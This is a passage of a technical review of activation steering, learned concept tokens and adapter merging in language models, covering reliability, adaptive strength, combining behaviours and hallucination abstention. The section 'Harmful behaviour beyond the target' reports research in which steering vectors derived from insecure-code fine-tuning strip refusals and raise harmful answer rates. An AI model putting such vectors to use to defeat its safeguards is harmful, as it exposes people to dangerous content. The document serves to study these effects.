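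If αs is much longer than the original activation, the rescaled vectors that later layers read point in almost the same direction at every position. This could explain the repetition, because those layers have little information left about what the model has just written and keep predicting the words most closely associated with the steering vector.

Braun and colleagues infer this account from the text that steered models produce, so it remains a hypothesis. They tested one consequence of it by skipping the vector at any position where κ was already above 1. In Gemma-3-4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

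### One vector, many prompts

Steering can work on average but do nothing or backfire on some prompts. Braun's thesis builds on *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), who tested CAA vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. By Braun's account, the effect varied widely between prompts, and steering made the intended answer less likely on a substantial share of them. A preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", explained part of this variation. Vectors also had weaker effects when the test prompts contained new instructions for or against the behaviour. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the behaviour or its examples.

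Braun looked for that cause in the activations used to compute a vector. He used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, he computed a CAA vector at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. He compared the two possible answers by their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. He counted steering as having backfired on a question if it lowered the intended answer's logit relative to the other answer's.

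Two properties of the training examples predicted success. The first is how well the pairs agree on a direction. Let Δᵢ be the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it for pair i. Then

agreement = average over all pairs of (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between one pair's difference and the steering vector. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

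The second is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two averages and computes

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √( (v⁺ + v⁻) / 2 )

where m⁺ and v⁺ are the mean and variance of the projections with the behaviour, and m⁻ and v⁻ are those without it. The value is large when the averages are far apart compared with the spread around them.

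Two invented behaviours, with two pairs each and activations of only two numbers, show what these measures add:

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, without → with | (0, 0) → (2, 1) | (0, 0) → (4, 3) |
| Second pair, without → with | (1, 1) → (3, 0) | (3, 3) → (3, 0) |
| Differences | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (4, 3) and (0, −3) |
| Steering vector | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cosines | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.80 and 0 |
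| Agreement | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Positions without | 0 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Positions with | 2 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| d′ | 4.0 | 1.8 |

A and B have the same steering vector, which points right, but it suits both pairs only in A. In B, the second pair's difference points straight down, so steering to the right doesn't bring that activation any closer to its counterpart along the steering direction. If a pair's difference pointed left, its cosine with the steering vector would be negative, and steering would push the activation the wrong way.

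Agreement can also change while the steering vector and d′ stay the same, because only agreement depends on how the examples are paired. If (0, 0) in behaviour A were paired with (3, 0), and (1, 1) with (2, 1), both differences would point exactly to the right and agreement would rise to 1.

Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ each correlated with larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, and these correlations were statistically significant. Both measures require only the training activations, so an engineer could use them to screen out poor vectors before steering.

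More examples would probably not improve the vectors that steer poorly. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500, so the average had stabilised even where individual pairs gave different directions. Changing the prompts did not help much either. Braun tried seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to work poorly on the same behaviours.

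He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That could explain low agreement, but so could a set of questions that mixes several behaviours under one name. Even when d′ is low, a direction other than the difference in means might separate the two classes better, since classes that overlap along one line can be separate along another. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and the choice between two answer tokens, so it is still unclear whether these measures predict success in long answers.

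High separation does not guarantee strong steering. In AxBench, difference-in-means vectors had high separation but did not steer strongly. Braun's measures can be used to rank behaviours for one kind of vector, but not to compare that kind with others.

### Adapting the strength to the input

If a fixed strength is too weak for some activations and too strong for others, the obvious remedy is to compute it separately for each one. In-Distribution Steering (IDS), the method of Vogels and colleagues, does this in four steps:

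1. It records activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour, and compresses them to the few directions that account for about 40% of the variation.
2. It measures how far an activation is from the centre of this group with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the group varies little. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the group falls.
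3. At each layer and position, it picks the largest α that keeps the steered activation within the limit. If no α can, it picks the one that comes closest.
4. It steers only at layers where the vector distinguishes the two groups of prompts well.

If the behaviour's activations were centred at 1 on the κ scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would be about 2. An activation at −1 would then get a strength of 1.5, and one at 1 would get 0.5. IDS therefore pushes each activation to the far edge of the normal range, not to its centre.

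Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with CAA at two fixed strengths and with MERA, another adaptive method, which steers only activations that fall short of a set threshold. They tested six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Their score is the fraction of answers lacking the target behaviour that steering corrects. For example, raising the share of answers with the behaviour from 20% to 60% corrects half of the remaining 80% and scores 0.5. If steering makes the behaviour less common, the score is negative and gives the fraction of answers with the behaviour that were lost. They also report perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model predicts more easily. The table averages their results for open-ended answers over the six models.

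| Method | Hallucination | Preference for immediate rewards | Refusal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 7.7 |

IDS was the only method that worked on all three behaviours. It ranked third of four on perplexity, with text slightly less predictable than CAA's. On refusal, CAA at strength 1 did nearly as well as IDS and had lower perplexity in every model. MERA collapsed on refusal, which fits the idea that steering needs an upper limit. Its average strength on that task in Gemma-2-2B was more than twice that of IDS, and one answer degenerated into repetitions of "Here". However, Vogels and colleagues had calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-filtering task, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

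It is less clear how much of the gain comes from adapting the strength. On Gemma-2-2B, the average strength of IDS over all layers and positions was 1.5 to 4 times that of CAA at strength 1. CAA might have done better on hallucination and immediate rewards at a higher fixed strength, but Vogels and colleagues tried none above 1.5. A fairer test would tune CAA's fixed strength for each behaviour, as AxBench does, before comparing CAA with IDS.

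### Harmful behaviour beyond the target

Steering can change an answer in unintended ways even when the text stays fluent. Braun and colleagues found little of this among their four properties, except that steering towards toxicity also made sentiment more negative. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious side effect. Their title refers to the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it malicious more broadly.

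They fine-tuned a model with LoRA on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, without the answers, and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector. They added this vector to the original model at strength 3, at two to four neighbouring layers, while the model processed the prompt and generated the first three tokens.

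The test used two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300 requests). GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was both harmful and coherent. Without steering or fine-tuning, at most 4.3% of any model's answers were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
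| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

The steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones in every case. In Qwen3.5-27B, a control vector built the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers, and nearly all of its answers were coherent, so coding fine-tunes in general probably don't produce vectors with this effect. The exact rates are less certain, because a separate run on StrongREJECT with the same model, strength and layers gave 33.6% instead of 23.3%.

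Cao and colleagues describe steering as more dangerous than fine-tuning, but strength 3 adds three times the average difference that fine-tuning made at those layers. The results depended heavily on strength when they steered layers 0–15 of Qwen3.5-27B. The share of answers that were both coherent and harmful was 0.3% at strength 1, 8.6% at 2, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. The share fell at the highest strengths because few answers were still coherent. At strength 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At strength 5, only four were coherent.

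The test is also narrower than the title suggests, because both benchmarks ask directly for harmful content and a high rate mainly shows that the model has stopped refusing. In the original finding, models gave malicious answers to innocent questions, sometimes while still refusing harmful requests. The results are good evidence that a vector from insecure code weakens refusals on many subjects, but weaker evidence that it gives a model bad intentions.

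These results also don't show that a vector for brevity or sentiment would have the same effect, because the vector used here comes from a model trained to do harm. But there is some reason for concern about ordinary vectors. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusals, and vectors trained for harmless purposes, such as producing a fixed output format, made models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers.

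### Untested side effects of learned words

The experiments with learned words by Hewitt, Park, Berthon and their colleagues include no comparable test of whether a word makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Some of the experiments measured fluency or accuracy and tried rewording the request, but none measured how often a word backfires on individual prompts.

Researchers could run both kinds of test mostly with existing tools. A learned word has no strength setting, but they could create one by multiplying δ, the change training made to the starting embedding, by a factor α. They could then measure the concept and the quality of the text as α grows. To test for side effects, they could add Gemma's word for wrong answers to the StrongREJECT requests, with a neutral word as a control, and check whether it also weakens refusals. That word is a good candidate because it too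 comes from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

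## Combining several behaviours at once

People often want several things from one answer, such as Spanish, lower case and fewer than 50 words. A control that works alone may fail when combined with another. Gemma's learned words did worse on two-concept requests than on single ones, and ~short and ~kidmode weakened each other in Mistral. Neither study tried the same combinations with steering vectors or adapters. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) tested learned words, CAA vectors, merged LoRA adapters and written instructions on the same task.

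### Behaviours that a program can check

A program can verify each of the chosen behaviours, so no language model has to judge success. Each behaviour has its own learned word, called a steering token.

| Category | Behaviours | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German | German |
| Length | 10–50, 50–70, 70–90 or 90–120 words | 70–90 words |
| Formatting | Lower case, upper case, title case | Title case |
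| Structure | One to five sentences | Three sentences |

The paper counts 15 behaviours, although this list comes to 17 if it includes every number of sentences from one to five.

An answer passes only if it meets every demand in the request. For example, a 52-word answer in Spanish fails if the request was for 10 to 50 words in Spanish. This test is stricter than the harmonic mean that Hewitt and colleagues used for short, numerical and likely answers.

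A combination is "unseen" if it includes at least one behaviour held out from the training of the composition token, an extra embedding that joins the words in a request. The held-out behaviours still have learned words, trained on as many examples as those for the other behaviours.

### Distilling an instruction into a word

The words for Gemma and Mistral came from training on example answers. Radevski and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself. The teacher is the frozen model reading a question x with a written instruction, such as "Answer in French." The student is the same frozen model reading x followed by the new word. Both then process the same answer, and at each position both give a probability to every possible next token t. The loss measures how far apart they are:

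L_dist = Σ P_teacher(t) log [ P_teacher(t) / P_student(t) ]

This loss, the KL divergence, is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives a French token a probability of 0.9 and an English one 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The loss is 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04. Gradient descent changes only the new word's embedding, which starts as the average of the instruction's token embeddings.

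Before comparing the student's and teacher's outputs, the researchers divide all logits by a temperature of 10. Two tokens whose logits differ by 10 normally have odds of about 22,000 to 1, and the division reduces this to 2.7 to 1. The student therefore has to match the teacher's ranking of unlikely tokens as well as its first choice. The researchers also multiply the loss by the square of the temperature to compensate for the rescaling.

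Each behaviour had 50,000 training questions. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the answers, but these only supply the text on which teacher and student are compared. The target is always the smaller model's own response to the instruction, which is given in one of ten wordings picked at random. A word trained this way should match the instruction rather than beat it, and for single behaviours it did. In Qwen3-8B, the main test model, the words succeeded 92.0% of the time and the instructions 91.7%.

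### The composition token

In a second stage, Radevski and colleagues froze these words and trained the composition token on pairs of seen behaviours from different categories. This time the teacher received two written instructions, and the student received the question, one word, the composition token and the other word. Because the words were frozen and the same token had to serve every pair, training favoured a token that works for pairs in general.

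A penalty keeps the token from turning into a copy of one of the words:

L = L_dist + 0.5 × Σ cos²(e_and, e_b)

Here e_and is the composition token, e_b is the word for behaviour b, and the sum runs over the seen behaviours. The penalty is zero when the token is at right angles to all of these behaviours' words. A cosine of 0.6 with the Spanish word and 0 with the rest would add 0.18 to the loss. The token starts as a vector of zeros so that it isn't initially biased towards any behaviour.

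In tests on Qwen3-4B, the words satisfied 49.7% of unseen pairs without a composition token. Adding a token trained without the penalty raised this to 66.9%, and training it with the penalty raised it to 69.1%. The penalty made a much larger difference when the token started as a copy of the embedding for "and", raising accuracy from 55.2% to 70.8%.

For the zero start, the penalty's effect is hard to distinguish from noise. A separate test gave 67.6% with no penalty, 65.0% at half the usual weight, 69.1% at the usual weight and 63.9% at twice that weight.

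Radevski and colleagues conclude that the token has captured the general idea of composition. They note that it resembles nothing in the vocabulary, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to its nearest neighbours, but acknowledge that starting from zero and applying the penalty make this likely. The token's performance on combinations outside the training set is better evidence for their conclusion.

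### Results on pairs and triples

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every demand. A "seen" triple combines three seen behaviours, although the composition token was trained only on pairs. The order gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst ordering of the same behaviours, averaged over combinations.

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples | Order gap, pairs | Order gap, triples |
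|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | none | none |
| LM-Steer | 18.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | none | none |
| Merged LoRA | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 | none | none |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Words in a row | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 55.8 |
| Words joined by ordinary "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| Words with composition token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 5.3 | 25.5 |
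| Words, composition token and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 15.2 |

The learned tokens scored about five points higher than written instructions on unseen combinations, but only with the composition token. Without it, they scored lower than instructions in every case. The advantage therefore depends on the second training stage, and no other method in the table was trained on pairs.

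Single words for seen behaviours succeeded 94.7% of the time. If successes were independent, pairs would succeed about 90% of the time and triples about 85%. Placing words in a row fell short of these rates by 8 points for pairs and 25 for triples. The composition token removed nearly all of this shortfall, raising accuracy to 90.9% for pairs and 83.1% for triples.

Unseen combinations are also inherently harder, since even written instructions, which need no training, were 19 points less accurate on unseen pairs than on seen ones. One reason is that German capitalizes all nouns, which conflicts with some letter-case requirements.

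Much of the words' advantage came from tests that combined title case with a language or a length. Some of this lead may come from averaging over poorly worded instructions. Each test drew one of ten templates at random, and two of them become "Make all letters title case" and "Use only title case letters in your answer", which make little sense because title case applies to words. A user would pick a clearer sentence, but Radevski and colleagues don't report accuracy for the best template.

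The order of the behaviours matters because the model processes each word using only the words before it. For combinations of three behaviours, order changed accuracy by an average of 25.5 points with the composition token and 18.1 points with instructions.

Some of these figures differ between the paper's tables. Elsewhere, the order gaps for triples are 21.2 and 15.1, and instructions are 52.1% accurate on unseen triples instead of 54.0%. Neither difference changes the ranking.

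Qwen3-30B also rated the quality of the answers that met every demand, on a scale from 1 to 5. For pairs of behaviours, the average was 4.9 for both instructions and words with the composition token, 4.7 for merged LoRA, 1.3 for LM-Steer and 1.1 for CAA.

### Other models and a fourth behaviour

Most of the advantage over instructions is specific to Qwen. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations in eight models.

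| Model | Pairs: instructions | Pairs: words | Pairs: both | Triples: instructions | Triples: words | Triples: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 54.0 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 8B | 67.8 | 67.0 | 76.3 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
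| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 39.9 | 37.4 | 49.5 | 21.1 | 18.8 | 26.7 |

On triples, instructions beat the words by less than three points in Llama 8B, OLMo and Gemma. Using both was best in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and in Llama 8B it scored 12.7 points higher than instructions alone. Radevski and colleagues take this to mean that words and instructions have complementary strengths. But using both also states every demand twice, and they do not test a prompt that repeats each instruction, which would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

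The researchers also trained a word for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and used it as a fourth behaviour in Qwen3-14B. The composition token was still the one trained on pairs. When the number of behaviours rose from three to four, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 53.5% for words and from 70.6% to 64.4% for instructions. The order gap for words rose to 60 points. The researchers describe the drop as contained and the result as strong evidence of a real composition operator. The token does still help with combinations larger than any in its training, but words went from 6 points ahead of instructions to 11 points behind. Using words and instructions together reached 67.5%.

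### Merging adapters

To combine LoRA adapters, engineers can add their weight changes. If B₁A₁ is the change for French and B₂A₂ the change for short answers, the merged weights are

W = W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

where w₁ and w₂ set each adapter's share. Both changes alter the same weights, so they can undo each other. Radevski and colleagues used a technique called DARE to reduce the overlap. It sets a random fraction of each adapter's numbers to zero and enlarges the rest to make up for the loss. If DARE kept a tenth of the numbers and multiplied them by ten, both adapters would have a surviving number in the same place only 1% of the time.

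They trained one rank-8 adapter per behaviour with the same data and distillation loss as the words, which makes this the best-matched comparison in the study. No adapter was trained on a pair of behaviours, so the split into seen and unseen pairs applies only to the composition token. They conclude that merged adapters fail to generalize, based on a drop in accuracy from 81.5% on seen pairs to 44.8% on unseen ones, but for adapters this drop shows which behaviours are harder to merge.

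The fair comparison is between merged adapters and words in a row, since neither was trained on pairs. On seen behaviours the two score almost the same, at 81.3% and 81.5% for pairs and 59.6% and 58.4% for triples. The words did much better on combinations that included a held-out behaviour. The paper does not report the adapters' single-behaviour scores, so it is unclear whether merging caused that gap or the adapters for German and title case were already weak.

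LM-Steer's poor result probably has a technical cause. The method multiplies the model's final activation by a trained matrix, stored as a product of two thin matrices, P₁P₂ for one behaviour and Q₁Q₂ for another. For combinations, Radevski and colleagues added the thin matrices before multiplying:

(P₁ + Q₁)(P₂ + Q₂) = P₁P₂ + Q₁Q₂ + P₁Q₂ + Q₁P₂

The last two terms each multiply a factor of one behaviour's matrix by a factor of the other's, though the two were never trained together. With three behaviours there are six such terms. Multiplying each behaviour's own factors first and then adding the results would avoid them. The researchers instead attribute the failure to LM-Steer's design, which was meant for soft preferences such as sentiment and suits exact constraints poorly.

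### Why summed vectors interfere

Steering vectors are even easier to combine because an engineer can just add them. Whether the sum works depends partly on the angle between the vectors. In this example, the vector for brevity is (1, 0), and the table pairs it with four possible vectors for technical detail. The last two columns show how far the sum moves an activation along each vector's direction.

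| Vector for detail | Cosine with brevity | Sum | Shift towards brevity | Shift towards detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (−1.8, 2.4) | −0.6 | (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.8 | 2.4 |

When the two vectors are at right angles, each has its full effect. When they partly oppose each other, each loses 60% of its effect. When they partly agree, both overshoot, which can damage the text as a high steering strength does. In the last row, the vector for detail points the same way as in the second row but is three times as long, and the sum moves the activation away from brevity. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a rotation method for several attributes, calls this problem geometric interference. It uses a score that is positive only when every attribute improves, because an average can be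 positive even when one attribute gets worse, as in the last row.

When two steering vectors conflict, the obvious fix is to make them orthogonal (at right angles). If the vector for brevity is (1, 0) and the vector for detail is (−0.6, 0.8), removing the part of the detail vector that lies along brevity leaves (0, 0.8), and the new sum is (1, 0.8). Brevity now gets its full shift, but the shift along the original detail direction is only 0.04. This doesn't matter if the removed part was there only because the detailed training examples happened to be long. But if the model needs longer answers to give more detail, the behaviours themselves conflict, and changing the angle between the vectors won't resolve that.

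*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that orthogonal vectors made steering more robust but did not eliminate interference. The activations for warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, probably because some examples written to show one trait also showed the other.

### What CAA's collapse measures

CAA satisfied 0.5% of unseen pairs of behaviours and 0.1% of unseen triples. Even the few answers that passed had an average quality of 1.1 out of 5, so the model was producing broken text. These results therefore cannot show how well steering vectors combine behaviours at a usable strength.

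The set-up makes broken text likely. Radevski and colleagues added all the vectors at layer 10, each at strength 3, a value they chose using single behaviours. Two vectors of equal length at right angles add up to a vector 1.4 times as long as either, and three add up to one 1.7 times as long. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries with one vector, fluency fell sharply even at strengths below 2. Radevski and colleagues also give no CAA scores for single behaviours, so it is unclear whether the vectors failed only in combination or had already failed alone.

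These behaviours are poorly suited to averaging. A vector for "70 to 90 words" has to stop the model at the right length, which is hard to do by adding the same vector at every position. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues considered a separate vector for each length impractical and used one vector for conciseness at different strengths. Their vectors for output format worked about 30% of the time without a written instruction, compared with 60–90% for written instructions. If each demand succeeded independently 30% of the time, an answer would meet two demands 9% of the time and three under 3% of the time. Low scores for vectors are therefore unsurprising even without interference, though CAA's scores were much lower than these estimates.

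The words also benefited from training on 50,000 examples per behaviour. The gap between 0.5% and 76.9% therefore reflects that training, the choice of layer, the strength and the extra stage on pairs, and does not isolate the advantage of acting at the input.

### Different layers for different vectors

Experiments designed around vectors have had less discouraging results. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) combined five CAA vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat, including ones for agreeableness, wealth-seeking and myopia (a preference for immediate rewards). They tried eight ways of merging the vectors into a single vector, using sums or averages, weighted or unweighted, added or subtracted. With the merged vector, only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction.

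They then added all five vectors at the same time, each at a different layer from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as they did with a single vector. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less reliably. Political sycophancy did not change, but it had barely changed when its vector was used alone. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

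Stolfo and colleagues also used separate layers, in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They steered format together with length, and lower case together with avoiding a given word. In both experiments, compliance with both demands rose. Their way of setting the strength for formats may have helped. Let u be the steering direction, scaled to length 1, and z̄ the average position along u of activations from prompts that contain the instruction. For a new activation x, the strength is

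c = z̄ − x · u

Adding cu moves the activation to z̄. If z̄ is 1 and an earlier vector has already moved the activation to 0.6, the formula adds only 0.4. This reduces overshooting when vectors overlap, provided the earlier vector's effect persists through the layers in between. The experiments were small, and the researchers expect problems when instructions conflict.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, argue that plain addition is poorly regarded mainly because earlier studies chose layers and strengths badly. They tuned the layer and strength for each attribute in two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion weights. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, language worked best at layer 6 and conciseness at layer 14, so a single shared layer, as in the CAA test above, would have been the best choice for at most one of them.

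Even with this tuning, steering towards both another language and concise answers generally scored lower than prompting for both. This was the weaker of the two pairings, and the results varied widely between languages. One answer listed as a success responds to a question about vaccination and herd immunity with a short, ungrammatical German sentence that leaves out herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to overlap between the vectors. The language and conciseness vectors were close to orthogonal but overlapped slightly at later layers, more so for languages that need more tokens per sentence. They suggest that vectors may have to be orthogonal to combine well. Two pairings are weak evidence for this, and the overlap was small. Making the model write briefly in a language it writes less well may be harder for reasons unrelated to the overlap.

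### Training vectors to share a model

Vectors can also be trained together so that they interfere less. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, did this with a method called MAT-Steer. Each vector θ has a gate, a trained function that looks at an activation a and returns a number between 0 and 1:

a ← a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ + …

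The gate should be near 1 where the text needs correcting and near 0 elsewhere, so two vectors rarely steer the same token strongly. Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones, and penalties discourage unnecessary steering. Another penalty sums the squared cosines between the vectors, using the same formula that keeps the composition token apart from the words. After adding the vectors, the method rescales each activation to its original length, so using more vectors cannot enlarge it.

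They trained vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias in Llama-3.1-8B and used all three at once on a multiple-choice test for each.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| LoRA, trained on example answers | 54.0% | 55.5% | 57.3% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 53.3% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
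| LITO, the best earlier steering method on two of the tests | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

MAT-Steer did best on all three. Merging adapters lowered scores by less than two points compared with an ordinary LoRA, a much smaller drop than in Qwen. However, this test is easier than that of Radevski and colleagues, who required a single answer to meet every demand. Here each question concerns one attribute, so the scores show that the vectors do not interfere with each other. Radevski and colleagues also criticize the lack of a comparison with a written instruction.

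Making the steering vectors orthogonal accounts for a small part of the gain, and deciding where to steer mattered more. On the truthfulness test, Nguyen and colleagues got 53.8% accuracy from the basic training objective alone and 54.4% after adding the orthogonality penalty. Removing that penalty from the full method lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 59.7%. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when they instead removed the penalty that limits how many vectors act on a token, and to 57.4% when they removed the one that protects activations that need no correction.

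MAT-Steer trains its vectors together, so adding a new behaviour means retraining all of them. The composition token avoids this, as seen with the later JSON word, but it is sensitive to order. Radevski and colleagues discuss MAT-Steer but leave it out of their experiments. The only method they test that adds steering vectors to a middle layer is CAA, which is untrained.

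## Suppressing hallucination with a negated word or a subtracted vector

Several of the suppression tests above used behaviours that the models rarely show by default, so there was little to suppress. Hallucination, which means stating something false or unsupported as fluently as something true, is a better test because models do it without being asked to.

A model that hasn't learned when a university was founded can avoid a wrong answer only by declining to give one, which researchers call abstaining. Abstaining more often is easy, but it can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a useful test has to count both.

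### A word trained on definitions

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new token for hallucination without any examples of hallucinated answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs that define hallucinations in different ways and use the term 102 times in total. The researchers replaced every occurrence with the new token, then trained its embedding e_c in a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They used the likelihood loss to make the paragraphs more probable. They trained on the paragraphs one at a time for 200 passes, then on all of them joined into a single text for another 200.

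Sastre and Rosá showed in earlier work that a single embedding can memorize one text word for word. It can't do this for many definitions, because several begin with the token and continue differently. The researchers hypothesize that the best compromise among the definitions is the embedding that best captures the concept.

The loss does not guarantee that, because it rewards anything that makes essays about hallucination easier to predict, including their style. The training text also contains no questions for the model to answer or decline. The words for Gemma and Mistral were learned from example responses, which show the behaviour directly, but here the frozen model has to get from a description of a behaviour to doing or avoiding it.

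### Fewer wrong answers because of fewer answers

The test used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model received only the question and a system prompt containing "Do not generate" or "Generate" followed by the new word. Two comparison prompts used the ordinary word "hallucinations", one of them preceded by all 20 paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the responses into correct, hallucinated and unanswered, and its labels closely matched human labels on 100 responses.

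| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | Unanswered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Learned word, negated | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Learned word, asserted | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| "Hallucinations", negated | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| "Hallucinations", negated, with definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

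Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct. With the negated word, it is 17.6 / (17.6 + 21.9), or 44.6%, slightly lower than with no instruction. The negated word reduced hallucinations by 6.8 percentage points and correct answers by 7.5, so unanswered questions rose by 14.3.

Deleting answers at random would have worked just as well as the negated word. The model attempts 53.8% of the questions with no instruction and 39.5% with the negated word. Randomly deleting the uninstructed answers until only 39.5% of the questions had one would leave 18.4% of the questions with correct answers and 21.1% with hallucinated ones. Both figures are slightly better than the negated word's. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes the general point that random withholding lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision".

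The ordinary word lowered hallucinations further than the learned one, to 19.1%. The 2.8-point gap could be chance with 1,000 questions, but the result gives no sign that training a new word was worthwhile here, since Llama already responds to an existing word for hallucinations.

Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model cannot predict which of its answers will be wrong. They point out that the learned word and the prompt with definitions had nearly identical totals but often gave different outcomes on the same question. Their agreement statistic implies that the outcomes matched on about 64% of questions, compared with 45% expected by chance. For example, the model correctly gave 1838 as the founding year of Virginia Commonwealth University with the learned word, but gave 1968 with the definitions. On a question about a French pilot, it gave the right name only with the definitions.

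With the asserted word, hallucinations rose by only 2.5 points, which could also be chance. Correct answers fell substantially, which lowered precision from 46.7% to 34.6%. Unanswered questions rose too, by 6.1 points, although an instruction to hallucinate gives a model no reason to decline to answer. Some of the abstention with the negated word may therefore come from having an odd instruction in the prompt, regardless of its meaning.

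*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) similarly reports that adding an "Unknown" option to a question made models abstain much more, and attributes this to the extra option itself rather than its meaning. Repeating the HotpotQA experiment with a prompt that forbids something irrelevant, such as islands, would show how much of the 14.3-point rise depends on the concept of hallucination.

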